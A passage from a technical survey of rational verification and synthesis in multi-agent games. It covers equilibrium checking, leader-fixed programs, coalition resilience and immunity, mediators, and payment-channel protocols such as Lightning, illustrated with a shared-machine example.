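The fine does not stop an agent that is indifferent to it. Suppose agent 3 wants service but does not care about money. In one equilibrium, agents 1 and 3 both request in round 1 and break the machine, and if it survives that round, all three request from then on. Agent 1 pays nothing because it is acting in its own turn. Agent 3 pays the fine, but it could not have obtained service by waiting, because agents 1 and 2 would then have broken the machine. This threat is not credible, since agent 1 would have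 to request in agent 2's round and pay a fine to carry it out, but a Nash equilibrium can still depend on it. A saboteur can break the machine by requesting in agent 1's turn, whether or not doing so is part of an equilibrium.

Equilibrium design also assumes that the designer knows the whole game, including how much each agent values each state, and can collect the fines. Wooldridge and colleagues mention that a designer with useful private information can instead reveal some of it to change agents' beliefs and therefore their choices.

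### Do agents play equilibria, and who knows their goals?

A-Nash checks only equilibria, but agents that choose their strategies separately may not reach one. When two agents use the machine and both rank a broken machine last, every equilibrium is safe. In one equilibrium, agent 1 uses the odd rounds and agent 2 the even rounds, and in another they swap. But if agent 1 follows its strategy from the first equilibrium and agent 2 follows its strategy from the second, both request the machine in round 1 and it breaks.

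Nakanishi, Takata and Seki (2024), in *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games*, define a verification problem in which all agents are rational, all know this, all know that the others know it, and so on. They criticise Nash equilibrium for assuming that every agent knows the others' strategies completely, which their definition does not require. Their complexity analysis covers strategies that depend only on the current position.

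Gutierrez and colleagues defend Nash equilibrium only as a natural starting point, and note that methods like theirs may also work for other solution concepts, such as the core, which applies to agents that can make binding agreements.

In practice, the designer can tell the agents which equilibrium to play. If the designer publishes a rota and every agent expects the others to follow it, no agent gains by deviating alone, and the designer needs to check only that one profile. The fine for out-of-turn requests also singles out one rota. Agents that avoid fines cannot collide, whether or not their strategies form an equilibrium.

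The other main objection is that equilibrium checking requires knowing what the agents want. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) responds that identifying the high-level objectives of a person or a complex robot may be easier than modelling their behavior, which ordinary model checking would require.

This is plausible when an agent's goal is clear from its role, as with a bidder in an auction. But a rough idea of the goal may not be enough. On the two-agent machine, the verdict depends on whether an agent that gets no service prefers the machine intact or does not care. Both descriptions fit an agent that "wants to use the machine", and we could not tell which is right by watching it take turns.

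A verifier can repeat the check for every plausible combination of goals. With five candidate goals for each of three agents, that means 125 checks, and passing them all does not show that the system is safe if an agent has a goal outside those five.

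## Checking one fixed agent against rational responses

A developer usually controls only one agent in the system. A-Nash fits this case poorly because it covers equilibria in which the developer's own agent behaves in ways its program would never produce. A developer who already has the program can check something narrower, namely whether the system stays safe when this agent runs exactly that program and the others respond rationally.

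Brice calls the agent with the fixed program the leader. His agents receive numerical payoffs, and a goal that an agent either achieves or misses is the special case with payoffs 1 and 0. Write μᵢ(σ) for agent i's payoff on the run that the profile σ produces. Then σ is a leader-fixed Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i other than the leader and every strategy σᵢ′ of that agent:

μᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, σᵢ′) ≤ μᵢ(σ).

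The equilibrium condition does not apply to the leader, because the leader's program is fixed and does not switch to a better strategy. In a leader-fixed subgame-perfect equilibrium, the condition also holds after every history that is possible under the leader's program. The other agents' strategies in a leader-fixed equilibrium are a Nash response or a subgame-perfect response to the program, depending on the type of equilibrium.

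The program passes the check for a threshold t if the leader's payoff exceeds t under every response. To check a safety property, a developer can set the leader's payoff to 1 on safe runs and 0 on unsafe ones, with t = 0.

### What committing to a program changes

In the shared machine example, suppose again that every agent ranks a broken machine last. With three agents, A-Nash fails for G ¬broken. But if agent 1's program always waits, every Nash response is safe, because a collision would need requests from both agent 2 and agent 3, and either of them would do better by waiting forever.

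If agent 1's program requests in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the check fails. When agents 2 and 3 both request in every round, neither can save the machine by stopping, because the other still collides with agent 1.

A program can also carry out threats that a rational agent would abandon. If agent 1's program requests in every round on a machine with only two agents, agent 2's best response is to wait forever, since a single request from agent 2 would break the machine. The program passes the check, and agent 1 gets every round.

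Agent 2's developer can run the same check on the same program and get the same result. If both developers deploy it, the machine breaks in round 1, because each result depends on the other agent adapting and neither does. A certificate for a fixed leader therefore covers co-players that respond to the leader's program, but not those whose developers have already committed to a program.

### Merging the program with the game

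The check takes the game and the program, which Brice represents as a finite-state machine. His games are turn-based, so each position belongs to one player, who picks the next one. The machine reads each position the run reaches and updates its memory. At the leader's positions, it also outputs a move.

A deterministic machine describes a program. A non-deterministic machine allows several moves or memory updates at some points, so it can describe a protocol that leaves its user some choices, such as a rule that lets a delivery robot take either of two corridors.

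The product construction turns the game and the machine into a single game:

1. Each position of the new game records a position u of the original game and a memory state p of the machine.
2. A new player called Demon picks the next memory state q from those that the machine allows.
3. If u belongs to the leader, Demon also picks the move, again from those that the machine allows. Otherwise the owner of u moves freely.
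4. Play continues from the next position with memory state q.

The leader no longer owns any positions. Demon always receives 0, so he never gains by deviating and can rationally resolve the open choices in any way. The equilibria of the new game therefore cover every strategy the protocol permits, along with every rational response to it. Brice proves that the protocol passes the check exactly when the leader's payoff exceeds t in every equilibrium.

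If the original game has |V| positions and the program has |Q| memory states, the new game has at most |V|·|Q| + |V|·|Q|² positions. For a game with 1,000 positions and a program with 10 memory states, that is at most 110,000 positions.

### Threats between the other agents

Fixing the leader's strategy does not stop the other agents from threatening one another. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* gives an example with three positions. The first player can stay at a or move to b. The second player can stay at b or move to c, which is a dead end. Both players want a high average reward per step, and both earn 1 for each step at b and 0 at a or c. We can add a leader that controls no position and earns the same rewards.

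The leader fails the check against Nash responses. If the second player plans to move from b to c, the first player gains nothing by leaving a. Staying at a forever is then a Nash response, and it gives the leader 0.

But the second player would do worse by carrying out this plan, receiving 0 at c instead of 1 at b. In every subgame-perfect response, the second player stays at b, the first player goes to b, and the leader receives 1. The leader therefore passes against these responses for every threshold below 1.

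Every subgame-perfect response is also a Nash response, so the subgame-perfect check is more lenient. Whether that leniency is justified depends on the co-players. A person who reconsiders at each step would not move to c, but software instructed to move there will do so even at a loss.

### How hard the check is

Brice gives the complexity of the check for four types of payoff:

| Payoff type | What each agent wants | Nash responses | Subgame-perfect responses |
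|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | The smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Mean-payoff | A high long-run average reward | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Discounted-sum | A high total reward, where the reward at step k counts λᵏ times its value (0 < λ < 1) | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem | At least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |
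| Energy | A running total of gains and losses that never falls below zero | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For a problem in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof that can be verified in polynomial time. Here the proof is a description of an equilibrium run on which the leader misses its threshold. Requiring subgame perfection does not raise the complexity of the check for the payoffs in the table, but it can for other payoffs. For example, if every agent wants to reach a target as soon as possible, the check is coNP-complete for Nash responses and PSPACE-complete for subgame-perfect ones.

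The target discounted-sum problem is to decide, given a discount factor λ and numbers a, b and t, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can solve every case. The problem arises in rational verification when two players receive opposite rewards and each can leave early for a fixed payoff. With suitable exit payoffs, both players are willing to stay only if the discounted sum is exactly t.

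With energy payoffs, the players' running totals can act as the counters of a simple computer whose halting problem is undecidable. Brice builds games in which some player gains by deviating whenever the run gets a counter's value wrong, so an equilibrium must simulate the computer correctly.

Partial methods remain for both payoff types. For discounted sums, a procedure can eventually confirm every program that passes, but it may run forever on one that fails. For energy payoffs and Nash responses, searching through finite-state strategy profiles eventually finds every program that fails, but no procedure can confirm every program that passes. With subgame-perfect responses, this search can miss failures, because an equilibrium that harms the leader may need infinite memory.

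The energy result matters for safety because "the battery never runs empty" is a safety property. A modeller can restore decidability by capping each battery's charge and recording its level in the state. Each agent's battery then multiplies the number of states by its number of charge levels.

### The temptation of chaos

The check can also pass a program because no rational response to it exists. Brice calls this problem the temptation of chaos and illustrates it with a mean-payoff game. Alice owns position a, where she can move to b or exit. Bob owns position b, where he can move back to a or exit. The leader owns nothing and always receives 0. The following average payoffs produce the effect:

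| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go back and forth forever | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Alice exits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob exits | 2 | 2 | 0 |

*Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2021) explains why this kind of game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Suppose it had one, and that the run has reached b. If both players were going to continue forever, Alice would exit to get 1 instead of 0. If Alice were going to exit, Bob would exit before her to get 2 instead of 1. So from b, the equilibrium must end with Bob's exit.

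Alice can therefore get 2 by moving to b and only 1 by exiting, so she never exits. But then Bob can get 3 by going back and forth forever, so he does not exit either, which contradicts the previous step.

No subgame-perfect response exists, so the statement "the leader receives more than 1 in every subgame-perfect response" is vacuously true. The check therefore certifies a payoff above 1 for a leader that always receives 0. It would also certify both a safety property and its negation.

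For the four payoff types in Brice's table, a finite-state program always has a rational response, except that a subgame-perfect response may not exist in mean-payoff games. This guarantee applies to turn-based games, so games with simultaneous choices, such as matching pennies, still need a non-emptiness test to check that a rational response exists.

### Testing against the most rational responses available

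Brice repairs the check by testing the program against responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating after any history. Every mean-payoff game has a smallest value of ε, written ε_min, for which such an equilibrium exists. The repaired check builds the program into the game and requires the leader's payoff to exceed t in every ε_min-subgame-perfect equilibrium. If exact equilibria exist, ε_min is 0 and the check is the same as before.

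In Alice and Bob's game, ε_min is 1. In one equilibrium at this tolerance, both exit at every opportunity. Alice then gets 1 but could get 2 by moving to b, so she forgoes a gain of exactly 1. The leader still receives 0 and now passes only for thresholds below 0, as it should.

The repaired problem is complete for P^NP, also called Δ₂P. The algorithm finds ε_min by binary search, using an NP solver at each step to check whether an equilibrium exists at the current tolerance. This takes polynomially many calls because ε_min has a short binary representation, as Brice proves. One more call checks whether some equilibrium at tolerance ε_min leaves the leader with t or less.

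Passing the check at ε_min does not protect the leader from agents that are slightly less rational. A developer can account for these agents by choosing a larger ε, which makes the check stricter by adding responses. The check is in coNP when ε is chosen in advance, so a larger ε does not make the problem harder in theory. The developer must still decide how large a gain the co-players might ignore.

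### Finding a program instead of checking one

If the program does not exist yet, the task is rational synthesis, which means finding a strategy for the leader. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) distinguishes an optimistic and a pessimistic version:

- Cooperative synthesis looks for a leader strategy and one rational response to it that together satisfy the property.
- Non-cooperative synthesis looks for a leader strategy that satisfies the property under every rational response.

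Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced the cooperative version, which, like E-Nash, suits a developer who can suggest an equilibrium. On the three-agent machine, a program that requests in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on is a cooperative solution because agents 2 and 3 can rationally take the remaining rounds. It fails as a non-cooperative solution because they can also rationally request in every round.

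Non-cooperative synthesis can succeed even when a worst-case guarantee is impossible. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and ω-regular Objectives* (Bruyère, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which another agent chooses left or right, and then the leader chooses. Both want to reach the same target, which they reach only if both go left. The leader cannot guarantee success, because the other agent might go right. But if the leader's program always goes left, the other agent's only rational response is to go left too, and both succeed.

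When payoffs are numerical, one may want to find the highest payoff the leader can secure. The Stackelberg value is the supremum of all thresholds t for which some leader strategy gives the leader more than t under every rational response. In the two-agent machine example, suppose agent 1 gets 2 if service occurs infinitely often, 1 if it doesn't but the machine stays intact, and 0 if the machine breaks. Agent 1's Stackelberg value is then 2, which it secures by requesting in every round.

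The temptation of chaos is a greater danger in synthesis, because the search may find a program that passes only by making rational responses impossible. Brice shows how this can happen with discounted sums. The leader's program makes it more profitable for another player to wait each extra round before moving, but waiting forever is a bad choice. Any finite wait could be improved by a longer one, so no rational response exists. The program therefore passes for every threshold, and the Stackelberg value is infinite. The program has to remember an unlimited number of rounds, so restricting the search to finite-state programs removes the problem for discounted sums, but not for mean payoffs, as Alice and Bob's game shows.

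### How synthesis works and where it becomes undecidable

To solve non-cooperative synthesis with subgame-perfect responses, Bruyère and colleagues construct a game for three players:

1. Prover 1 makes the leader's moves and so puts forward a candidate program.
2. Challenger proposes the other agents' moves and predicts which agents will achieve their goals.
3. Prover 2 can replace a proposed move with a deviation, to show that the agent making it would gain. Challenger then has to make a new prediction for the rest of the run.

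The two Provers win if the leader achieves its goal or if Challenger's proposals do not form an equilibrium. Prover 1 sees the moves on the run but not Challenger's predictions or Prover 2's interventions. If it saw those, it could tailor the program to one particular response, but a solution must be a single program that works against all of them. The algorithm then converts this game into an ordinary two-player parity game.

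The table shows the known complexity bounds for non-cooperative synthesis with parity goals. Each cell lists the lower bound or bounds first and the upper bound last.

| Responses | Any number of agents | Fixed number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | PSPACE to EXPTIME | NP and coNP to PSPACE |
| Subgame-perfect | PSPACE to 2EXPTIME | NP and coNP to EXPTIME |

The exact complexity is unknown in all four cases. If every agent only wants to reach a target and the number of agents is fixed, the subgame-perfect version can be solved in polynomial time. Cooperative synthesis with parity goals and subgame-perfect responses is NP-complete, so relying on the other agents to accept a suggested equilibrium also appears to make the computation easier.

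In 2024, *As Soon as Possible but Rationally* described the complexity of rational synthesis and verification as well understood, with only a few gaps. Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2026) have since studied more general preferences in *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences*. They represent each agent's preferences by an automaton that reads two runs side by side and accepts if the agent prefers the second. Such an automaton can express a priority order over several goals, or even cyclic preferences, which may arise when an agent weighs cost, performance and reliability against one another.

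With these preferences and Nash responses, checking a given program is PSPACE-complete, and so is cooperative synthesis. Non-cooperative synthesis is undecidable. A developer can still list finite-state programs and check each one. This search will find a finite-state program that passes if one exists, but otherwise it may never end.

Non-cooperative synthesis is also undecidable for energy payoffs. For discounted sums, it is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem. Brice lists its decidability as an open problem for mean payoffs with any number of other agents, even when the leader's program must have finite memory.

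## Coalitions and malicious participants

Checks based on Nash equilibria or Nash responses consider one agent changing its strategy at a time, and only changes that benefit that agent. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) describes two problems this can cause on a network. One person may control and coordinate a laptop and a phone that count as separate agents in the model. Agents in an equilibrium may also punish a deviator without regard for anyone else, so a single faulty device can block the whole protocol.

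*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) illustrates collusion with a game in which every player picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two get 2 and the rest get 0. In all other cases, everyone gets 0. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone gets nothing, but any two players can double their payoffs by switching together.

### Resilience and immunity

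*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) covers both colluding and malicious players in one definition. Let μᵢ again be agent i's payoff, and let (σ₋C, τ_C) be the profile in which the members of coalition C switch to the strategies τ_C while everyone else plays σ.

- σ is k-resilient if no coalition C of at most k agents has strategies τ_C such that μᵢ(σ₋C, τ_C) > μᵢ(σ) for every i in C.
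- σ is t-immune if μᵢ(σ₋T, τ_T) ≥ μᵢ(σ) for every set T of at most t agents, all strategies τ_T and every agent i outside T.

Resilience means that deviators do not gain, and immunity means that they do not hurt anyone else. Analysts of payment protocols also use a weaker form of immunity, under which agents who follow the protocol never end up with a loss.

A strategy profile is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and no coalition of up to k agents gains by deviating, even with the help of t others who may do anything. Brenguier uses a simpler version that requires only k-resilience and t-immunity. A Nash equilibrium is a (1,0)-robust profile.

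Halpern illustrates the difference between resilience and immunity with n agents at a bargaining table. If all of them stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Staying is k-resilient for every k, since nobody can get more than 2. But it is not 1-immune, because a single departure leaves everyone else with 0.

An agent may deviate because it wants something the designer did not expect, not because it is malicious or irrational. Halpern mentions the file-sharing network Gnutella, where users gained nothing by sharing files and risked lawsuits. Almost 70 percent of users shared no files, but the top 1 percent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses.

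Under a stronger definition of resilience, no coalition can deviate in a way that benefits even one of its members. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, recommend this version for cases where one player controls the coalition, for instance after hijacking several nodes of a network. They also let coalition members exchange messages during the game, because this can destroy an equilibrium. In their example, a player can pass and get 1, or guess another player's secret bit and get 5 if right and −5 if wrong. Passing is better than guessing blindly, but guessing becomes better if the player who knows the bit joins the coalition and reveals it.

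Small design choices can determine whether a system is robust. Brenguier analyses a file server that keeps waiting clients in two slots. In one version, the server checks the second slot only if the first is empty. A client who reconnects right after each download can then hold the first slot forever while the other client waits, so this version is neither 1-resilient nor 1-immune. The most promising version checks both slots in every cycle and prevents one client from occupying both.

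### Replacing a trusted mediator

Many games have no robust equilibrium, but adding a mediator, a trusted party that exchanges private messages with the players, can make one possible. Halpern's example is Byzantine agreement, in which a general and his soldiers must decide whether to attack, although up to t of them may be traitors. All loyal soldiers must reach the same decision, and if the general is loyal, that decision must match his preference. This is trivial with a mediator, because the general tells the mediator his preference and the mediator passes it on to everyone.

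Without a mediator, the players can try to get the same result by talking among themselves, which economists call cheap talk. Abraham and colleagues worked out when this is possible for n players who communicate in synchronised rounds:

| What the players have | Condition | Smallest n if k = t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 7 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and a punishment strategy | n > 2k + 3t | 6 |
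| Broadcast channels, with a small error | n > 2k + 2t | 5 |
| Cryptography, with a small error | n > k + 3t | 5 |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure, with a small error | n > k + t | 3 |

A punishment strategy lets all but k + t of the players make everyone worse off than in the equilibrium. Allowing a small error means that deviators may gain up to a chosen ε. A public-key infrastructure lets each player identify whose digital signature is on a message.

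The first four conditions are tight. Whenever one of them fails, some game has a mediated equilibrium that the players cannot reproduce with the resources in that row, though they may be able to do so in other games. Several proofs build on the impossibility of Byzantine agreement when a third or more of the players are traitors.

In the second row, the conversation cannot have a fixed maximum length, because the threat of punishment would then stop working at some point before the end. Abraham and colleagues use this result to show that an earlier three-player protocol with a fixed number of rounds cannot work in general.

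Real networks often have no synchronised rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) extends the theory to messages that can take arbitrarily long to arrive. The model then also has to specify what the players do if the conversation never ends.

Cheap talk replaces trust in an intermediary with trust in channels that nobody can intercept or, in the last row, in whoever runs the public-key infrastructure. Abraham and colleagues argue that people on the internet may find these easier to trust than an intermediary.

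A mediator can tell the agents when to request the shared machine, and cheap talk can reproduce that advice, but neither can stop an agent from making a request.

### Why the shared machine cannot tolerate one saboteur

Suppose each agent's payoff is 1 if the machine serves it infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Taking turns is then k-resilient for every k, because all agents already get the highest payoff. But it is not 1-immune, because one out-of-turn request breaks the machine and everyone loses service.

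A cleverer schedule would not help, because no profile that serves every agent infinitely often is 1-immune. The proof is short:

1. Let σ be a profile that serves every agent infinitely often, and let r be a round in which it serves agent 1. Agent 1 is then the only agent that requests in round r.
2. Let agent 2 follow σ₂ before round r and request in round r.
3. The history before round r is the same as under σ, so agent 1 still requests. The two requests collide and the machine breaks.
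4. Agents 1 and 3 kept to σ, but their payoffs fall from 1 to 0. So σ is not 1-immune.

The argument needs only one turn and one other agent, so adding agents, memory or punishments does not change the conclusion. If the agents randomise their schedule, the saboteur may have to guess when to strike, but a collision still has a positive probability.

There are immune profiles, but they are useless. If all three agents always wait, nobody is served, so no deviation can lower anyone's payoff. The same is true if all three always request and break the machine in round 1, so this profile is t-immune for every t. Immunity compares each agent's payoff with what it would have been without the deviation, so it does not imply safety. A verifier must also check that the intended run satisfies G ¬broken.

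Only 3-resilience excludes the profile in which all three agents always request. If two agents change their strategies while the third keeps requesting, neither of the two can get regular service, but all three gain if they switch to taking turns. The same reasoning applies to any profile that breaks the machine, so every 3-resilient profile is safe as long as the agents follow it.

The designer has to change the rules to protect the agents from a saboteur. A lock that ignores out-of-turn requests would make turn-taking immune to any number of deviators, as long as none of them can tamper with the lock.

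### Finding robust equilibria with the deviator game

An algorithm that looks for robust equilibria has to consider every coalition and everything it might do. Brenguier reduces this to a game between two players, the deviator game. Brice calls them Prover, who tries to show that an equilibrium exists, and Challenger, who tries to refute her. For simultaneous choices, the game works as follows:

1. Each position records a state of the original game and the set D of agents that have deviated so far. At the start, D is empty.
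2. Prover proposes an action for every agent.
3. Challenger accepts the proposal or changes some of the actions. Every agent whose action he changes joins D and never leaves it.
4. The original game moves to the state that the final actions lead to, and the next round begins.

Let pᵢ be agent i's payoff if Challenger accepts everything, and let D be the set of agents that deviate. To establish t-immunity, Prover must ensure that every agent i outside D gets at least pᵢ whenever D has at most t members. For k-resilience in the strong sense, no agent i in D may get more than pᵢ if D has exactly k members. If D has fewer than k members, no agent i may get more than pᵢ, because an outsider who benefits could have joined the coalition. Deviations by more agents than the limit allows do not count against Prover. A profile is robust exactly when proposing its actions is a winning strategy for Prover.

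The deviator game for the shared machine has 5 × 8 = 40 positions. Suppose Prover proposes taking turns, starting with agent 1. Challenger changes agent 2's action from "wait" to "request", and the game moves to the position (broken, {2}). Agents 1 and 3 now get less than they would have, so Prover fails the test for 1-immunity. She still passes the test for resilience, because agent 2 has gained nothing.

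With n agents, there are 2ⁿ possible sets D of deviating agents, so the deviator game can be exponentially larger than the original. But because D only grows, an algorithm can solve the game for one set at a time, calling itself whenever a new agent deviates. These calls are at most n deep, so the algorithm needs only polynomial memory.

Brenguier proved that deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for mean-payoff games with deterministic strategies. If agents can randomise but have no memory, the problem is in EXPSPACE. With both randomisation and memory, it is undecidable even for three agents with k = 1 and t = 0. Robust equilibria in that case are ordinary Nash equilibria, so the problem is undecidable even without large coalitions.

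### Strong secure equilibria and fair exchange

Instead of limiting how many agents deviate, one can limit what they are willing to sacrifice. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect*, assume that agents will harm others whenever it costs them nothing. A coalition C has a harmful deviation from σ if it has strategies τ_C such that:

- μᵢ(σ₋C, τ_C) ≥ μᵢ(σ) for every i in C, and
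- μⱼ(σ₋C, τ_C) < μⱼ(σ) for some j outside C.

A profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no coalition of any size can harm an outsider by deviating without also harming one of its own members. Taking turns in fixed rounds on the shared machine is a strong secure equilibrium, since deviators who break the machine lose their own turns too.

As with immunity, a profile that already gives everyone 0 passes trivially. Brice and colleagues therefore call a protocol safe only if it is a strong secure equilibrium in which nobody is wronged. If the protocol leaves some choices open, this must be true whatever the agents choose.

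Fair exchange is one application of the definition. Alice and Bob want to swap digital items, and an agent is wronged if it sends its item and gets nothing back. No protocol between only the two of them is safe, because either can keep the other's item and send nothing. The usual solution is a trusted third party that can force a cheating agent to hand over what it owes. In many protocols, the agents contact this party only if something goes wrong.

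Three agents who trade repeatedly may not need a trusted party. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items forever, and each acts as the intermediary when the other two trade. The others stop trading with anyone who cheats. If Charlie helps Alice take an item from Bob and give nothing in return, Bob stops trading with both of them. Alice gains an item, but Charlie gains nothing and loses Bob as a trading partner, so Charlie has a reason not to help. This deterrent depends on future trade, so if everyone knew which exchange was the last, Charlie could help Alice in that exchange without losing anything.

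The same definition can represent agents with very different motives:

- A fully hostile agent always has payoff 1, so nothing can harm it and it can join any attack.
- A trusted agent counts as wronged whenever anyone else is, so it cannot be part of a successful attack.
- The communication network has no interests and may help any attacker, but it must eventually deliver every message.

If Charlie is hostile, helping Alice becomes a harmful deviation because Alice gains, Charlie cannot lose, and Bob is wronged. The exchange protocol is then unsafe. Similarly, if agent 2 on the shared machine is hostile, the proof above shows that no profile serving agents 1 and 3 infinitely often is a strong secure equilibrium.

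An algorithm checks a protocol by searching for two runs. One follows the protocol. In the other, some agents deviate, each of them does at least as well as in the first run, and some other agent does worse. Finding a new protocol is harder and uses the deviator game. The table gives the complexity for parity goals, which depend directly on the states visited, and for goals defined by a separate automaton for each agent.

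| Task | Parity goals | Goals defined by automata |
|---|---|---|
| Check a protocol written as a single machine | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a safe protocol | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Checking a protocol is PSPACE-complete, even for parity goals, if the protocol consists of a separate machine for each agent. If the protocol is a single machine and the goals are parity goals, the running time is polynomial in the sizes of the game and the machine but includes a factor of 4ⁿ for n agents, which is 64 for three agents and about a trillion for twenty.

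### Coalitions with binding agreements

The definitions so far treat coalitions mainly as a threat, but agents that can make binding agreements may also form coalitions to avoid bad outcomes. *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games (Full Version)* (2023) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but two players will cooperate if they can make a binding agreement to do so.

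The core is the standard solution concept for agents that can form coalitions. A profile is in the core if no coalition has a joint strategy that makes all its members better off whatever the other agents do. Resilience, by contrast, assumes that the other agents keep their original strategies. In Halpern's game of zeros and ones, "all pick 0" is not 2-resilient, because two players gain by switching to 1 while the others stay at 0. But with four or more players it is in the core, because the pair gets nothing if an outsider also picks 1.

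*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023) introduces the core to rational verification and shows that ATL* can express it. The resulting decision problems range in complexity from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME.

On the shared machine, every profile in the core is safe, because if a profile breaks the machine, all three agents get payoff 0 and can agree to take turns instead. The core contains taking turns, so it is not empty. This result assumes that all three agents want service and that something enforces their agreement. A saboteur could sign the agreement and still break the machine.

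### Where k and t come from

A proof of (k,t)-robustness is only useful if its limits k and t are realistic. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) observe in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* that work on fault tolerance has traditionally just assumed a limit on the number of "bad guys", such as a third or half of the participants.

One argument for limiting the coalition size k is that large coalitions are hard to coordinate. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern add that the right limit may depend on the payoffs. *TRAP* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) shows how it does so for blockchains, whose participants must agree on each new block of transactions. A coalition that makes them disagree can spend the same money twice, as attackers did in 2020 with US$5.6 million in the currency Ethereum Classic.

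TRAP rewards coalition members for exposing their coalition. The participants first reach a provisional decision. If a coalition causes a disagreement at this stage, its signed messages prove the fraud. A member who reveals this proof before the decision becomes final can win a reward, paid from the other members' deposits. If the reward is larger than one member's share of what the coalition would steal, a member gains more by exposing the coalition than by colluding.

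The protocol works if n > max(3k/2 + 3t, 2(k + t)), where n is the number of participants, k the number who would collude for profit and t the number who are malicious. Seven participants can therefore include two who would collude and one who is malicious. The paper's example for seven participants swaps these two numbers, which violates the condition. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much can be stolen, which in a payment system can be as much as the total value of the transactions in question.

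The limit t depends on what kinds of fault the designer expects. Some consensus protocols still work when just under half of the participants crash and stop responding. In *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults*, Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021) proved that if k + 2t ≥ n, no protocol among n participants can in general withstand t crashes and k participants who profit from disagreement, unless it rewards betrayal. So a protocol for seven participants that tolerates three crashes cannot also tolerate even one participant who profits from disagreement, unless it offers such a reward.

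*Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) argues that protocols should use failure probabilities for individual machines instead of a fixed limit on failures, because "up to f machines can fail" is too crude a description of real faults.

The probability that a t-immune system faces more than t malicious agents depends heavily on whether agents fail independently. If each of seven agents independently has a 1 percent chance of turning malicious, the probability that a 1-immune system faces more than one malicious agent is about 0.2 percent. But if all seven run the same software and have a 1 percent chance of turning malicious together because of a single flaw, that probability is 1 percent, and raising t from 1 to 6 would not reduce it. Measured deviation rates can help with such estimates, but an assumed limit on the number of malicious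 agents is of little use if one attacker can freely create new identities.

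## Payment protocols checked for harmful deviations

No schedule can protect users of the shared machine from a saboteur, because nobody can undo a collision. Designers of payment protocols, however, can make a cheater compensate the victim. A group at TU Wien developed a tool that checks whether such penalties work. Its main test case is Lightning, a payment network built on Bitcoin.

Bitcoin can process only tens of transactions per second. Lightning avoids this limit with payment channels. Two users deposit money at a shared address on the blockchain, Bitcoin's public ledger, and then pay each other by signing messages that change how they split the deposit. Only the opening and closing of the channel go on the blockchain. A user who closes the channel is supposed to post the latest split, but may still have an older one that gave them more money. To deter users from posting an old split,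 Lightning makes a user who closes the channel alone wait before spending the money. If the posted split is out of date, the other user can publish a revocation transaction during the wait and take the whole deposit.

### Three tests for an intended path

*Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols* (Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues, 2021) models these protocols as finite game trees, in which agents move one at a time and see all earlier moves. In the closing game, an agent's payoff is the amount it receives minus its share under the latest split, so a negative payoff is a loss.

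A protocol specifies an intended path through the tree, but not what agents should do after someone leaves it. The path has one of the following properties if some strategy profile σ that produces it does:

- Weak immunity: μᵢ(σᵢ, τ₋ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every agent i and all strategies τ₋ᵢ of the others. An agent that follows σ never makes a loss.
- Collusion resilience: no coalition C that leaves out at least one agent can raise the sum of its members' payoffs by deviating from σ.
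- Practicality: σ is a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Unlike t-immunity, weak immunity lets deviators deprive an honest agent of an expected profit, as long as they don't cause it a loss. But it must hold for any number of deviators.

Collusion resilience considers the colluders' total payoff because they can share their gains. Suppose three agents each get 1 on the intended path, and two of them can get 5 and −2 by deviating together. This does not violate k-resilience, since one of the two loses. But their total rises from 2 to 3, so the winner can compensate the loser and still profit. If they got 3 and −2 instead, their total would fall to 1 and they would have no reason to collude. Collusion resilience implies k-resilience for every k below the number of agents, because a deviation that benefits every colluder also raises their total.

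A path is secure if it has all three properties, but each property may rely on a different profile. *Divide and Conquer* (Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues, 2025) uses a game about a company that might enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the established firm gets p. If it enters, the established firm can share the market, which gives each p/2, or start a price war, which gives each −a.

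Staying out is weakly immune, because the firm can avoid a loss by sharing if the newcomer enters. It is also collusion resilient, because the firm can make entry unprofitable with a price war. But the firm can't do both, and once the newcomer has entered, sharing is more profitable. The newcomer therefore enters, so staying out fails practicality.

### How CheckMate searches for a defence

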